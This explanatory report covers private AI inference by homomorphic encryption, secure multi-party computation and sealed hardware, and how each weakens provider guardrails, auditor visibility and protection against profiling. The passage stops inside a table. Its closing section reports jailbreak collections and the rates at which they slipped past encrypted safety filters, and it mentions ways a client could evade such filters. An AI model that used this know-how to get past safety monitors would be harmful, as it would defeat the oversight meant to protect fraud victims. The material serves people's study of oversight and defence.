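# Private AI inference and oversight: hidden computation, weaker audits and profiling of people

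## What private inference hides, and from whom

Inference means using a trained AI model, and private inference hides the user's input, the model's parameters or both from at least one party involved. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Engineers have three main tools for private inference. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data among several computers, none of which can read it alone. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Most services available today run on TEEs, while a large academic literature concerns HE and MPC. Because TEEs rely on hardware and the other two rely on mathematics, findings about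 one approach do not automatically apply to the other.

When a language model runs in the ordinary way on a rented machine, the prompt, the answer and the weights are in its memory as plaintext (readable form). Anyone with enough privileges on the machine can read them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), and so can someone with physical access to it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a person who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom, and whose name and condition the operator could in principle sell to an insurer. They also mention ChatGPT users who accidentally published their sessions to search engines. A journalist identified one of them, who had asked for help with a résumé, and reported that the person did not get the job.

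Companies have similar worries about source code and contracts, and the owner of a valuable model may want to run it on someone else's computers without handing over a copy. Google has published working examples of homomorphic encryption (HE) for recommending content, detecting credit card fraud and spotting intrusions in network traffic. In all of these, one organisation gets a useful answer without another having to read the underlying records.

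### The five parties

Private inference can involve five parties, as when a bank sends a loan application to a company that scores credit risk. The bank is the *client*, which submits the input, and the scoring company is the *provider*, which owns or serves the model. The provider rents its machines from a cloud firm, the *host*. A regulator who wants to check the scores for unfairness is an *auditor*. The applicant is the *data subject*, the person whom the data describe, and may never use the system. With a consumer chatbot, the client and the data subject are often the same person, so it is easy to forget that they can differ.

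The table shows what each party can see in the usual design of each technique, assuming the protection works and the provider does not share its weights.

| Party | Ordinary inference | HE | MPC | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Own input and answer | Own input and answer | Own input and answer | Own input and answer, plus a signed statement of which code ran |
| Provider | Input, answer, weights, logs | Weights; encrypted input and answer; time and size of requests | Own weights; at most a meaningless share of the input; time and size | Own weights; time and size; anything else that the sealed code sends out |
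| Host | Input, answer and weights, if it looks | Weights; encrypted input and answer; time and size | One share of the input, and of the weights where the protocol splits them | Encrypted memory and traffic; time and size |
| Auditor | Whatever the provider or the law opens, including logs | Weights if the provider opens them; inputs only if the client decrypts them | Inputs only with the client's help or that of enough servers | The signed statement; logs only if the sealed code produces them |
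| Data subject | Nothing, unless someone tells them | Nothing, unless someone tells them | Nothing, unless someone tells them | Nothing, unless someone tells them |

The bottom row is the same for all three techniques because each protects data on behalf of whoever supplies it, which in the loan example is the bank.

None of the techniques hides everything from the provider or host either. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 HE and MPC systems for transformers, the design behind current language models. It notes that such systems can still leak the length of a text, the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the volume of traffic. The model's architecture usually stays visible too. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume *semi-honest* parties, which follow the protocol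 but try to learn from what they see. Only four clearly defend against a party that breaks the protocol.

### Homomorphic encryption

Suppose a very small model computes a score from two private numbers, a and b, using the formula 2a + 3b. Under HE, the client generates a secret key on its own device, encrypts a and b, and sends the two ciphertexts to the server. Adding two HE ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the sum, and multiplying them gives a ciphertext of the product, so the server can double the first ciphertext, triple the second and add the results. It returns the resulting ciphertext, which the client decrypts to get the score. The server never holds a, b or the score in readable form.

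A language model is a much longer chain of such steps, which creates two difficulties. One is that every encrypted operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and too much noise makes it undecipherable. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes how CKKS, a common HE scheme, handles this. A fresh ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication uses one up. When none remain, the server must run a computationally intensive refresh called bootstrapping before it can continue.

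The other difficulty is that additions and multiplications can only build polynomials, whereas transformers also need functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. Designers commonly approximate these functions with polynomials. Das and colleagues classify 40 of their 62 systems as running an approximate version of the model, 14 as running an altered one, and only seven as exact. An auditor who has tested the ordinary model may therefore have tested a similar but not identical model to the one that runs under encryption.

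In the setup that Yu and colleagues study, the server holds the weights in plaintext and the client holds the input. The client cannot see the weights because they never leave the server. If a separate host ran the server, it would see the weights unless the provider encrypted them too, which would take more computation.

### Secure multi-party computation

MPC reaches the same score by splitting each number into two shares. Let a = 4 and b = 5, and let all arithmetic be modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The client picks a random number, 60, as server A's share of a. Server B's share must then be 45, because 60 + 45 = 105, which leaves 4. The client splits b into 88 and 18 in the same way. Each server applies the formula to its own shares. Server A computes 2 × 60 + 3 × 88 = 384, which leaves 81, and server B computes 2 × 45 + 3 × 18 = 144, which leaves 43.

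| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 45 | 4 |
| b | 88 | 18 | 5 |
| 2a + 3b | 81 | 43 | 23 |

The client adds 81 and 43 modulo 101 and gets 23, which is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. Neither server learns a or b. Server A's share of 60 is compatible with every value of a from 0 to 100, since for each value there is exactly one share that server B might hold. If the two servers combine their shares, however, they can immediately recover a and b. The guarantee therefore depends on the organisations running the servers not colluding, which the mathematics can't ensure.

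So far the protocol hides only the input, and both servers know the weights, 2 and 3. To hide the weights too, the provider splits them into shares the same way. This makes multiplication harder. Neither server can multiply a weight by *a* on its own, because part of the product combines server A's share of one number with server B's share of the other.

The standard remedy is a stock of random numbers prepared in advance, known as Beaver triples. Suppose that the servers hold shares of two random numbers, 7 and 10, and of their product, 70, without knowing any of the three. To multiply the hidden weight 2 by the hidden input 4, they jointly reveal 2 − 7 and 4 − 10, which are 96 and 95 modulo 101. These masked values give nothing away, since 7 and 10 are random and secret. The product then follows from an identity:

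2 × 4 = 70 + (96 × 10) + (95 × 7) + (96 × 95), modulo 101

The four terms leave remainders of 70, 51, 59 and 30, which add up to 210, and that leaves a remainder of 8. Each server can compute its share of the sum alone, because every term is either public or a public number times something already in shares. But each multiplication uses one triple and requires one exchange of messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Designers reduce this overhead considerably by batching the multiplications into large matrix products. According to Das and colleagues, functions such as softmax, which are not simple sums and products, each take many rounds of messages and together account for most of the running time.

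There is also a limit to how well any protocol can hide the weights. According to Allen and colleagues, MPC reveals nothing about the inputs beyond what the result itself implies, but results can imply a lot. For example, a client who submits a = 1 and b = 0 to the small model above gets back its first weight.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A TEE instead works on readable data inside a sealed compartment. The processor encrypts the compartment's memory with keys that the operating system and the host's management software never have. On recent NVIDIA chips, this protection also covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a language model's computation, and the links between them.

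*Attestation* lets the client check that there is a TEE at the other end. In the procedure Asad and Grunseid describe, the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The client checks the signature and only then sends its prompt, over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The measurement is like a fingerprint, useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. Allen and colleagues point out that a client that accepts any validly signed measurement may be sending its medical question to a properly sealed program that forwards questions to an insurance company.

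Software inside the TEE reads plaintext, which is the important point for oversight. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of protecting prompts by measuring how much sensitive text reaches the remote machine in readable form. The share was 100 percent for a TEE and, by construction, zero for HE and MPC. A provider that uses a TEE can therefore run a filter or a logging program inside it, alongside the model, and attestation will let clients see that it has done so. Under HE or MPC, any such check has to run on data that no single server can read.

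Sealed hardware requires clients to trust more parties, and it has failed in use. A client has to trust that the manufacturer built no back door and that the chip has no exploitable flaw. It also has to trust the host, because the owner of the building can open the machine and, as Allen and colleagues explain, designers of server TEEs gave up some resistance to physical tampering for speed.

### Speed and cost in late 2026

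TEEs need not slow inference much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent in well-configured systems, but by 30 to 40 percent in some configurations of standard software. Most of that difference comes from a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds for every instruction that the main processor sends to a GPU. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per token, the work took 2.41 times as long with protection on when the instructions went one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when the software bundled them.

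Their study assumed the hardware was secure and measured the performance lost to its protections. The result agrees reasonably well with the losses of 4 to 8 percent that Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured on the previous generation of chips in *Confidential LLM Inference*. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports that, with protection on, the larger of two models could reach its capacity with fewer simultaneous requests.

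With costs this low, several companies sell TEE inference. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the first mass-market chatbot of the sealed type was Incognito Chat, which Meta announced on 13 May 2026.

By contrast, Das and colleagues estimate that HE and MPC need a thousand to a hundred thousand times the resources of ordinary inference. The first four rows below come from their review and include its projections for a 70-billion-parameter model. The fifth row comes from Yu and colleagues.

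| System | Technique | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | MPC, two servers and a dealer of random numbers | 23–38 seconds, not counting preparation | about 2 minutes |
| PUMA | MPC, three servers | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | HE and MPC combined | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | HE | 52 seconds if 32 queries share the work, about 28 minutes for one | 7.6 minutes shared, about 4 hours for one |
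| Cachemir | HE | under 100 seconds | – |

Ranking the systems by these numbers would be a mistake. SIGMA's time, for instance, leaves out the 255 to 419 gigabytes of key material that each query consumes, and Das and colleagues found only one pair among 1,891 whose results were directly comparable. The orders of magnitude are more reliable, as is the limit on model size. Since 2024, no conventional system in the review has run a dense model of more than 13 billion parameters, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, judged existing HE systems to be far from practical deployment.

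One newer result changes the assessment of speed, though not of size. On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort released a preview of Bel-0, a chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, entirely under HE. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports about two tokens per second on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and claims this is more than twenty times the speed of the best academic prototypes. The company's technical pages give 1.7 tokens per second, or roughly 0.6 seconds per token. Das and colleagues allow tens of milliseconds per token for an unencrypted model almost nine times as large. The delay for a single user is therefore no longer extreme, but the cost still is, because the eight GPUs serve one person at a time. Belfort estimates that sharing the hardware could yield 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million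 tokens.

Belfort's *Current limitations* lists the preview's other limits. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The server still learns the time, size and network address of each request, and it doesn't prove that it ran the model it was supposed to run. More seriously, all users of the preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt, including Belfort, can decrypt it. De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key therefore describes the intended product, not the preview, which Belfort recommends for test data only. Testers have run the system with their own keys, but each must first upload about 45 gigabytes of auxiliary keys.

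For now, anyone who wants to run a large model on hidden data will use a TEE. HE and MPC suit small models and jobs that can wait overnight.

### Three risks

Private inference prevents a provider from reading prompts, so the provider cannot sell them or notice fraud in them. The risks of private inference come from this inability to read prompts, and developers of the technology themselves warn of misuse.

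*Concealed computation* is computation whose content is hidden from those who would otherwise oversee it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two hundred letters to pensioners, each written as if from a grandchild who urgently needs money. An ordinary provider may have a *guardrail*, a filter that checks prompts, internal model signals or answers and blocks harmful ones, and its staff may close the account once they see the pattern. Under HE, the provider handles only ciphertexts, so a filter designed for readable text does not work and staff have no readable record to investigate afterwards. Any tendency to refuse that the model learned in training remains, because the same weights still produce the answer. With a TEE, the outcome depends on what the provider chose to put inside it.

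*Reduced auditor visibility* means that an auditor can inspect less of a system's inputs, outputs, parameters and logs. Suppose the regulator in the loan example hears that the scoring model turns down people from one part of town. Ordinarily, it could demand last year's applications and scores from the scoring company and check them for that pattern. If the company worked under HE, it has no readable records to hand over, so the regulator must go to the bank, which holds the key and may be reluctant to cooperate. The regulator can still submit invented applications and study the scores. But unless the system can prove which model it ran, the regulator can't be sure that the same model scored the real applicants.

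*Targeted profiling* means inferring facts about a particular person, or singling that person out, from combined data. For example, a supermarket has records of who buys cigarettes, and a life insurer has records of who declared themselves a non-smoker. With MPC, the two companies can find the people who appear on both lists without sharing the supermarket's receipts or the insurer's customer file. The protocol's guarantees cover only what the companies learn about each other's records, so the insurer can receive the matching names without any guarantee being broken. A customer whose premium then goes up took no part in the computation and may have no way of learning that it took place.

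## What cryptographic theory says an overseer can still learn

A provider that wants to stop fraud needs to know what an encrypted prompt gives away. For HE, the usual standard is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, write it as a game between a key holder and an attacker, who may be the provider itself:

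1. The key holder generates a secret key, plus public keys for encrypting messages and for computing on ciphertexts. The attacker receives the public ones.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, x₀ and x₁.
3. The key holder secretly sets a bit b to 0 or 1, encrypts x₀ or x₁ accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker examines the ciphertext and outputs a guess, b′.

The encryption is secure if every efficient attacker A satisfies

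Adv(A) = | Pr[b′ = 1 if b = 1] − Pr[b′ = 1 if b = 0] | ≤ negl(κ)

The first Pr is the probability that A guesses 1 when the ciphertext contains x₁, and the second is the probability that it does so when the ciphertext contains x₀. Their difference, Adv(A), is A's advantage, which is 0 for an attacker who guesses blindly and 1 for one who is always right. The security parameter κ sets the size of the keys, and negl(κ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/κ, 1/κ² or any other power of 1/κ as κ grows. "Efficient" excludes attackers with the enormous computing power needed to try every key.

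The attacker's two messages must have equal length, as *PixCrypt* (2026) specifies, because a longer message generally produces a longer ciphertext. Encryption must also be random, so that encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts. Otherwise the attacker could encrypt x₀ with the public key and check whether the result matched the ciphertext it was given.

### Why the provider cannot sort encrypted prompts

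Suppose a provider had a program that read encrypted prompts and flagged 90 percent of the harmful ones and 4 percent of the harmless ones. The provider could use it to win the game. It would choose two prompts of the same length, such as a request for a birthday letter to a grandmother (x₀) and a request for a letter to defraud her (x₁). It would then run the program on the ciphertext and guess 1 if the program flagged it.

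On average over such pairs, the provider would guess 1 with probability 0.90 when the prompt was harmful and 0.04 when it was harmless. Its advantage would be 0.86, and the encryption would be broken. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of rates, so if the encryption is secure, any program that works from ciphertexts alone must flag harmful and harmless prompts of the same length at practically the same rate.

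The server learns nothing more about the encrypted data by running the model on the ciphertexts. According to the website of PALISADE, an open-source HE library, an attacker with the public keys could have produced the results of such computations on its own. The server can also run a safety filter under encryption, but the verdict is another ciphertext, which it cannot read.

Now take 1,000 encrypted prompts, of which 10 are harmful. The game involves only one ciphertext, but the result extends to many. Imagine replacing the harmful prompts with harmless ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the provider's behaviour by a negligible amount, and ten negligible amounts still add up to a negligible one. The provider therefore does no better than a lottery. If it flags any 50 prompts, the average number of harmful ones among them is

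50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5

When the provider cannot read the prompts, an average of 49.5 of those it flags come from people who did nothing wrong, and about 60 percent of the time it catches no harmful prompt. To catch half of the harmful prompts on average, it would have to flag half of all prompts. If it could read them, a filter with the rates above would flag about 49 prompts and catch 9 of the 10 harmful ones.

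This conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is that learning with errors, the mathematical problem behind the encryption, is hard, which nobody has proved. The second is that the server does not have the secret key, but in Belfort's preview it does. For MPC, the secret shares described earlier give a similar result without the hardness assumption, provided the servers do not pool them. No similar result holds for a TEE, where a filter can read the prompts.

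### What the provider can still see

The average of 0.5 applies to a provider that looks only at ciphertexts. Suppose all ten harmful prompts came from one new account, which sent 50 prompts in an hour. The provider would catch all ten by flagging that account, without breaking any encryption. IND-CPA does not cover information about accounts and timing, so an overseer can still use it.

| What stays visible | What an overseer can do with it | Why it can mislead |
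|---|---|---|
| Account and network address | Suspend or restrict an account, ask for identification, follow up a complaint | Many people may share an account, and a banned user can open another |
| Time of each request | Compare it with outside events, such as a wave of scam letters | Many harmless requests arrive at the same time |
| Length of prompt and answer | Tell a short question from a long document, set a maximum | Harmful and harmless texts have similar lengths |
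| Number of requests | Set daily limits, look into unusual volumes | A school writing 200 reports looks like a fraudster writing 200 letters |
| Anything that someone later decrypts | Read it, for example when a victim hands over a letter | It usually arrives after the harm, and only if someone shares it |

Limits on volume may be the most useful of these measures, because the provider doesn't have to guess what the content is. With a cap of 20 letters a day, a fraudster who wants 200 needs ten days or ten accounts. But the provider cannot count letters directly, so it has to limit both the number of answers and their length.

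Better privacy engineering can remove some of these signals. For example, *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that computes safety filters under encryption, fills the unused positions after a refusal with end-of-text tokens, up to the maximum length of an answer. If a service padded every answer this way, the provider could no longer learn anything from an answer's length, though the service would have to compute the empty positions.

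Sharing decrypted results is riskier than the table suggests. An auditor might reasonably ask a client for some decrypted outputs and the matching ciphertexts. Li and Micciancio showed that this can reveal the secret key in CKKS, the HE scheme used for language models in Cachemir and in the work of Min and colleagues.

A much simplified version shows how. Let the secret key be s = 3, the message 20 and the random noise 1, with arithmetic modulo 101 as before. Encryption picks a random number, 40, and computes 20 + 1 − 40 × 3 = −99, which is 2 modulo 101. The ciphertext is the pair (40, 2). Decryption computes 2 + 40 × 3 = 122, which leaves 21, the message plus its noise. Anyone who sees both the ciphertext and the 21 can solve

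2 + 40 × s = 21, modulo 101

and the only solution is s = 3. An exact scheme would round away the noise and release 20, and the same equation would then give 56, a wrong key. In this toy case an attacker could try a few noise values, but real ciphertexts contain thousands of them.

Li and Micciancio recovered real keys within seconds from all the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS, after computations as ordinary as a mean or a variance. They describe hospitals that upload encrypted records to a cloud service, which sends an investigator only approved statistics. The investigator might be able to use those statistics to recover the key and read every patient's record. CKKS satisfies IND-CPA, but that security definition assumes the attacker never sees a decrypted result, so Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger one in which the attacker does. It is much safer for an auditor of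 a chatbot to ask for the text of an answer than for the raw decrypted numbers, because the text shows only which token was chosen at each step.

### Why the client cannot tell which model ran

IND-CPA protects the client's input but not the model. Hiding the model requires a separate property, which *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, 2018) calls evaluation privacy. If a server applies a secret function F to a message M, the returned ciphertext should reveal nothing about F beyond what M and the answer F(M) already imply. This protects the provider's investment, but the client also receives no trace of how the server reached the answer.

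Albrecht and colleagues point out that the server could compute a different function G and return an encryption of G(M). IND-CPA does not rule this out. In the scoring model from earlier, 2a + 3b, the client submits 4 and 5 and should get 23. If the server saves effort by computing 2a + 2b, the client decrypts 18, which looks just as plausible.

Most designs exclude this possibility by assuming a semi-honest server, which by definition runs the agreed model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) notes, in describing MPC, that correctness and privacy are separate goals. The assumption may suit two hospitals that trust each other's staff but are not allowed to share records. It suits a regulator poorly, because the regulator wants to find out whether the company follows the rules.

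*Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards* (Martindale, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a study of nuclear inspections, describes two stronger assumptions. A *malicious* party may deviate from the protocol in any way to corrupt the result or obtain private data. A *covert* party may do the same but has a reason to avoid getting caught, so the protocol only has to detect cheating with high probability. Covert security needs fewer computing resources, and for a company that could lose its licence, the covert assumption is probably more accurate than either extreme. But few of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed defend against either kind of party.

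Providers have a financial motive to cheat. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) mentions providers that run smaller models than they advertise. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds less obvious savings, such as storing the weights at lower precision, dropping earlier parts of a conversation or reusing an answer to a similar question.

### What a proof of the computation would add

*Verifiable computation* lets a server show that it performed a particular calculation, without the client having to repeat it. Encryption can help, because a server that cannot read its inputs cannot recognise which ones are tests.

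*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client can check that a provider is running the right model when the model's weights are public. The client hides three random test tokens in its encrypted prompt and blocks any interaction between them and the real text. It then compares the scores it gets back for the test tokens with the scores it already knows the right model should give. Across repeated runs of the same model, the scores differed by at most 10.9 in total. They differed by at least 471 after a single step of further training, and by more than 329,000 between different models. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore separated runs of the right model from every substitution the researchers tried.

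Pal and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the check. A server can process only part of the prompt and still pass if that part includes all the test tokens. If three test tokens are added to a prompt of 100 tokens, a server that skips one token at random passes with probability 100/103, or about 97 percent. Skipping one token saves almost no computation, but it may make the answer wrong.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole for public models by checking the large matrix products that make up most of the computation. The client takes a random combination of the server's results and compares it with values prepared in advance, so a false product has roughly a one in a trillion chance of passing. In the mode that also hides the prompt, Maverick generated about 18 to 22 tokens per second with a model of 72 billion parameters, which is much faster than conventional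 HE or MPC. But the client in that test was a trusted GPU in the same machine as the server's GPU, and it did all the other steps of the model itself.

When the weights are secret, the client cannot prepare such values. A provider can instead publish a *commitment*, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and attach a *zero-knowledge proof* to each answer. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the answer and reveals nothing else about them. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Merbaum and colleagues quote 58.8 seconds for Anthropic's FlashProve to prove a single token from a model with 400 billion parameters, plus about 21 seconds to check the proof.

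Song makes proving faster by checking only a random sample of the computation. If at least half of the work is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. But at this default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from half to 10 percent takes about 6.6 times as many checks. Proving is still slow even with sampling. One proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, under looser settings than these.

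| System | Hides the prompt from the server | Hides the model | Shows which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Yes | No | By a spot check |
| Maverick | Yes, in its privacy mode | No | Yes |
| MOSAIC, a system Merbaum and colleagues tested for comparison | Yes | Yes, from the server | No |
| FlashProve-Next | No | Yes, from the client | Yes, up to a set share of errors |

No system in the table does all three. Some designs combine HE with proofs, but Merbaum and colleagues note that either component alone can use orders of magnitude more resources than the original computation. In practice, a client who wants all three relies on TEE attestation, which replaces the proof with trust in the chip manufacturer.

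A valid proof can show an auditor that the scoring company used the committed model on an application, but the model can still be biased, and the application can still contain false data.

### Who can profile people depends on who can decrypt

If only the user of a chatbot holds the key, HE still lets the provider run a second computation on the encrypted prompts, for instance to estimate whether the user is pregnant. The user would not necessarily notice. But the estimate would be encrypted under the user's key, and the provider could not read this profile because it cannot tell an encrypted yes from an encrypted no.

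The provider could still learn the estimate from what the user's device does. Suppose the provider also writes the app and hides the estimate in the encrypted reply. The app decrypts the reply and loads an advertisement for either pushchairs or bicycles, depending on the estimate. The provider sees which advertisement the app requests and so learns the estimate. A semi-honest provider would not do this, but IND-CPA does not prevent it, because the attacker in the IND-CPA game never sees how the key holder reacts to a decrypted message.

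Albrecht and colleagues warn of a worse situation, in which an attacker can temporarily get ciphertexts of its choice decrypted. No HE scheme can fully withstand this attack. The attacker can add 1 to the encrypted message it wants to read, ask for the new ciphertext to be decrypted, and subtract 1 from the result. An overseer who wants to rule out hidden profiles therefore has to examine the client's software as well as the server's.

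In the loan example the key belongs to the bank, which can read every score and profile its applicants as it likes.

Alternatively, the provider may receive the output. In the MPC example, the two servers ended with shares of 81 and 43, and the client added them to get 23. If the servers send those shares to the provider instead, the provider can add them to get 23, and no other step changes. As with the supermarket and the insurer, the agreed result can be a list of names.

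A third party can also hold the key. Martindale and colleagues describe a research institute that gives its public key to several hospitals. The hospitals encrypt their records and send them to a server, which runs a model on them and returns the encrypted result to the institute. The institute is meant to decrypt only that result, but its private key can decrypt everything the hospitals sent, so it could read the raw records if the server passed them on. The parties may therefore need a contract that forbids this, though it would offer little protection if one company controlled both the server and the institute.

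Splitting the key reduces this danger. Albrecht and colleagues describe two hospitals that each hold part of a key, so both must take part in every decryption. Either hospital can refuse to reveal a result it considers improper, but the patients hold no part of the key, so they have no such veto. The people who control the keys can also create a conversion key, which lets a server turn ciphertexts for one reader into ciphertexts for another without reading them. An auditor should therefore check who can create conversion keys as well as who can decrypt the data today.

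In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the code inside the sealed area controls who receives the output, so attestation helps only a client who knows what that code does with the results.

These results describe what each party could do but don't measure how often anyone does it. Suppose an HE service receives 1,000 prompts on each of two days, of which 10 are harmful on the first day and 900 on the second. If the accounts, times and lengths match, the provider cannot tell the two days apart. It therefore cannot estimate the rate of misuse from its encrypted traffic, and finding few cases would not be evidence that there were few. Any estimate has to come from services that can read their traffic, from victims and investigators, or from clients who agree to disclose what they asked.

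## Experiments with safety filters that run on encrypted prompts

A server can run a safety filter on an encrypted prompt, but it cannot read the filter's verdict. In September 2026 Min and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. Their system, HE-Guardrail, runs entirely under homomorphic encryption (HE) and replaces a harmful answer with a refusal without decrypting either.

Min and colleagues assume a semi-honest server but a malicious client. The client may submit any prompt, including a *jailbreak*, which is worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. It may also search the decrypted output for traces of a withheld answer. However, they assume that the client follows the encryption protocol. This excludes, for instance, a client that encrypts one prompt for the model and a harmless one for the filter. A real fraudster would have no reason to respect that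 limit. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, showed with image classifiers that a malicious client can manipulate the results of protocols designed for semi-honest clients.

### Withholding an answer without reading it

With readable text, a filter computes a score, compares it with a threshold, and the program then sends either the answer or a refusal. Under HE the program cannot choose between the two, because it cannot see how the comparison came out. HE-Guardrail turns the choice into arithmetic. The server computes an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the filter accepts the request and close to 0 if it rejects it. For each token of the reply, the server then returns

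Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

Here Y is the token that the model chose and R is the matching token of a stock refusal. Each is written as a list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. The client gets Y if g is 1 and R if g is 0. The server performs the same steps either way.

The noise is there because g is never exactly 0. The server can only approximate the comparison with a threshold, and CKKS adds small errors of its own. Min and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The model has chosen the first token, the refusal calls for the fourth, and g is 0.01:

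0.01 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.99 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99)

The client's software picks the largest entry and displays the refusal. But a client who looks at the raw numbers sees 0.01 in the first position and knows which token the server tried to withhold. The client could read the whole answer by doing this for every token.

The server therefore draws a fresh list of small random numbers for each token, keeps it secret, and multiplies it by 1 − g, so that accepted answers receive almost no noise. If the random numbers are (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client decrypts approximately

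(0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94)

The refusal still has the largest entry, but the third entry is now larger than the first, and the random values hide the trace of the withheld token. The experiments measured the filters' decisions, not the strength of this noise, so it is unknown how well the noise would hide the token from a persistent client.

### What the three filters inspect

Min and colleagues adapted three existing filters, each of which looks at something different.

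Llama Guard inspects the prompt. Meta introduced it in *Llama Guard* (2023) as a language model that sorts prompts and answers by type of risk. Min and colleagues used the third version, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and further training on 13 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and defamation (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It scores the words "safe" and "unsafe", and HE-Guardrail blocks the request if "unsafe" scores higher. The filter doesn't have to write an explanation, which would be very slow under encryption.

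*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) inspects the model's internal state, the long list of numbers into which the model converts a prompt. The researchers found that harmful prompts shift these numbers in a characteristic direction, and that jailbreaks also shift them in a second direction associated with compliance. The filter measures how closely a new prompt's shift lines up with each direction and blocks the prompt only if both match. In the encrypted version, this check takes a few operations on 4,096 numbers that the server has already computed.

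*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) inspects gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would need to change to make a particular reply more likely. The researchers paired each prompt with the reply "Sure" and found that unsafe prompts produced similar gradients in certain parts of the model, while safe prompts did not. The filter compares a new prompt's gradients with a stored unsafe pattern and blocks the prompt if the average similarity exceeds 0.25. To compute these gradients, the server has to work backwards through the whole model under encryption.

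JBShield and GradSafe need access to the model's internals, which an outside company using the model through an ordinary interface doesn't have. An HE server runs the model itself, so it has this access, although all the values it handles are encrypted.

### How many harmful answers got through

Min and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with 2,215 prompts or conversations from six published collections. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

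| Attack collection | Attempts | No filter | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP (prompts shared online) | 1,000 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GCG (computer-optimised text) | 100 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| AutoDAN (computer-optimised text) | 100 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| DrAttack (disguised requests) | 100 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| MultiJail (requests in another language) | 315 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
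| ActorAttack (conversations over several turns) | 600 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| Average of the six | – | 11.0 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 |

Encryption had very little effect on these results. The encrypted filters reached the same verdict as their plaintext versions in 99.7 percent of cases. In *SoK*, an independent comparison of plaintext filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran GradSafe on the same model. It let through 59.9 percent of IJP prompts, 77 percent of GCG prompts, 4 percent of AutoDAN prompts and 42 percent of DrAttack prompts. The encrypted version let through the same percentages.

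The filters were weak, and the averages make Llama Guard look somewhat better than it was because they give 100 AutoDAN prompts as much weight as 1,000 IJP prompts. Counts calculated from the percentages show each filter's effect more clearly. Without a filter, 297 of the 2,215 attempts produced a harmful answer.

| Filter | Attempts blocked | Harmful answers prevented | Harmful answers remaining |
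|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1,108 | 70 | 227 |
| JBShield | 190 | 0 | 297 |
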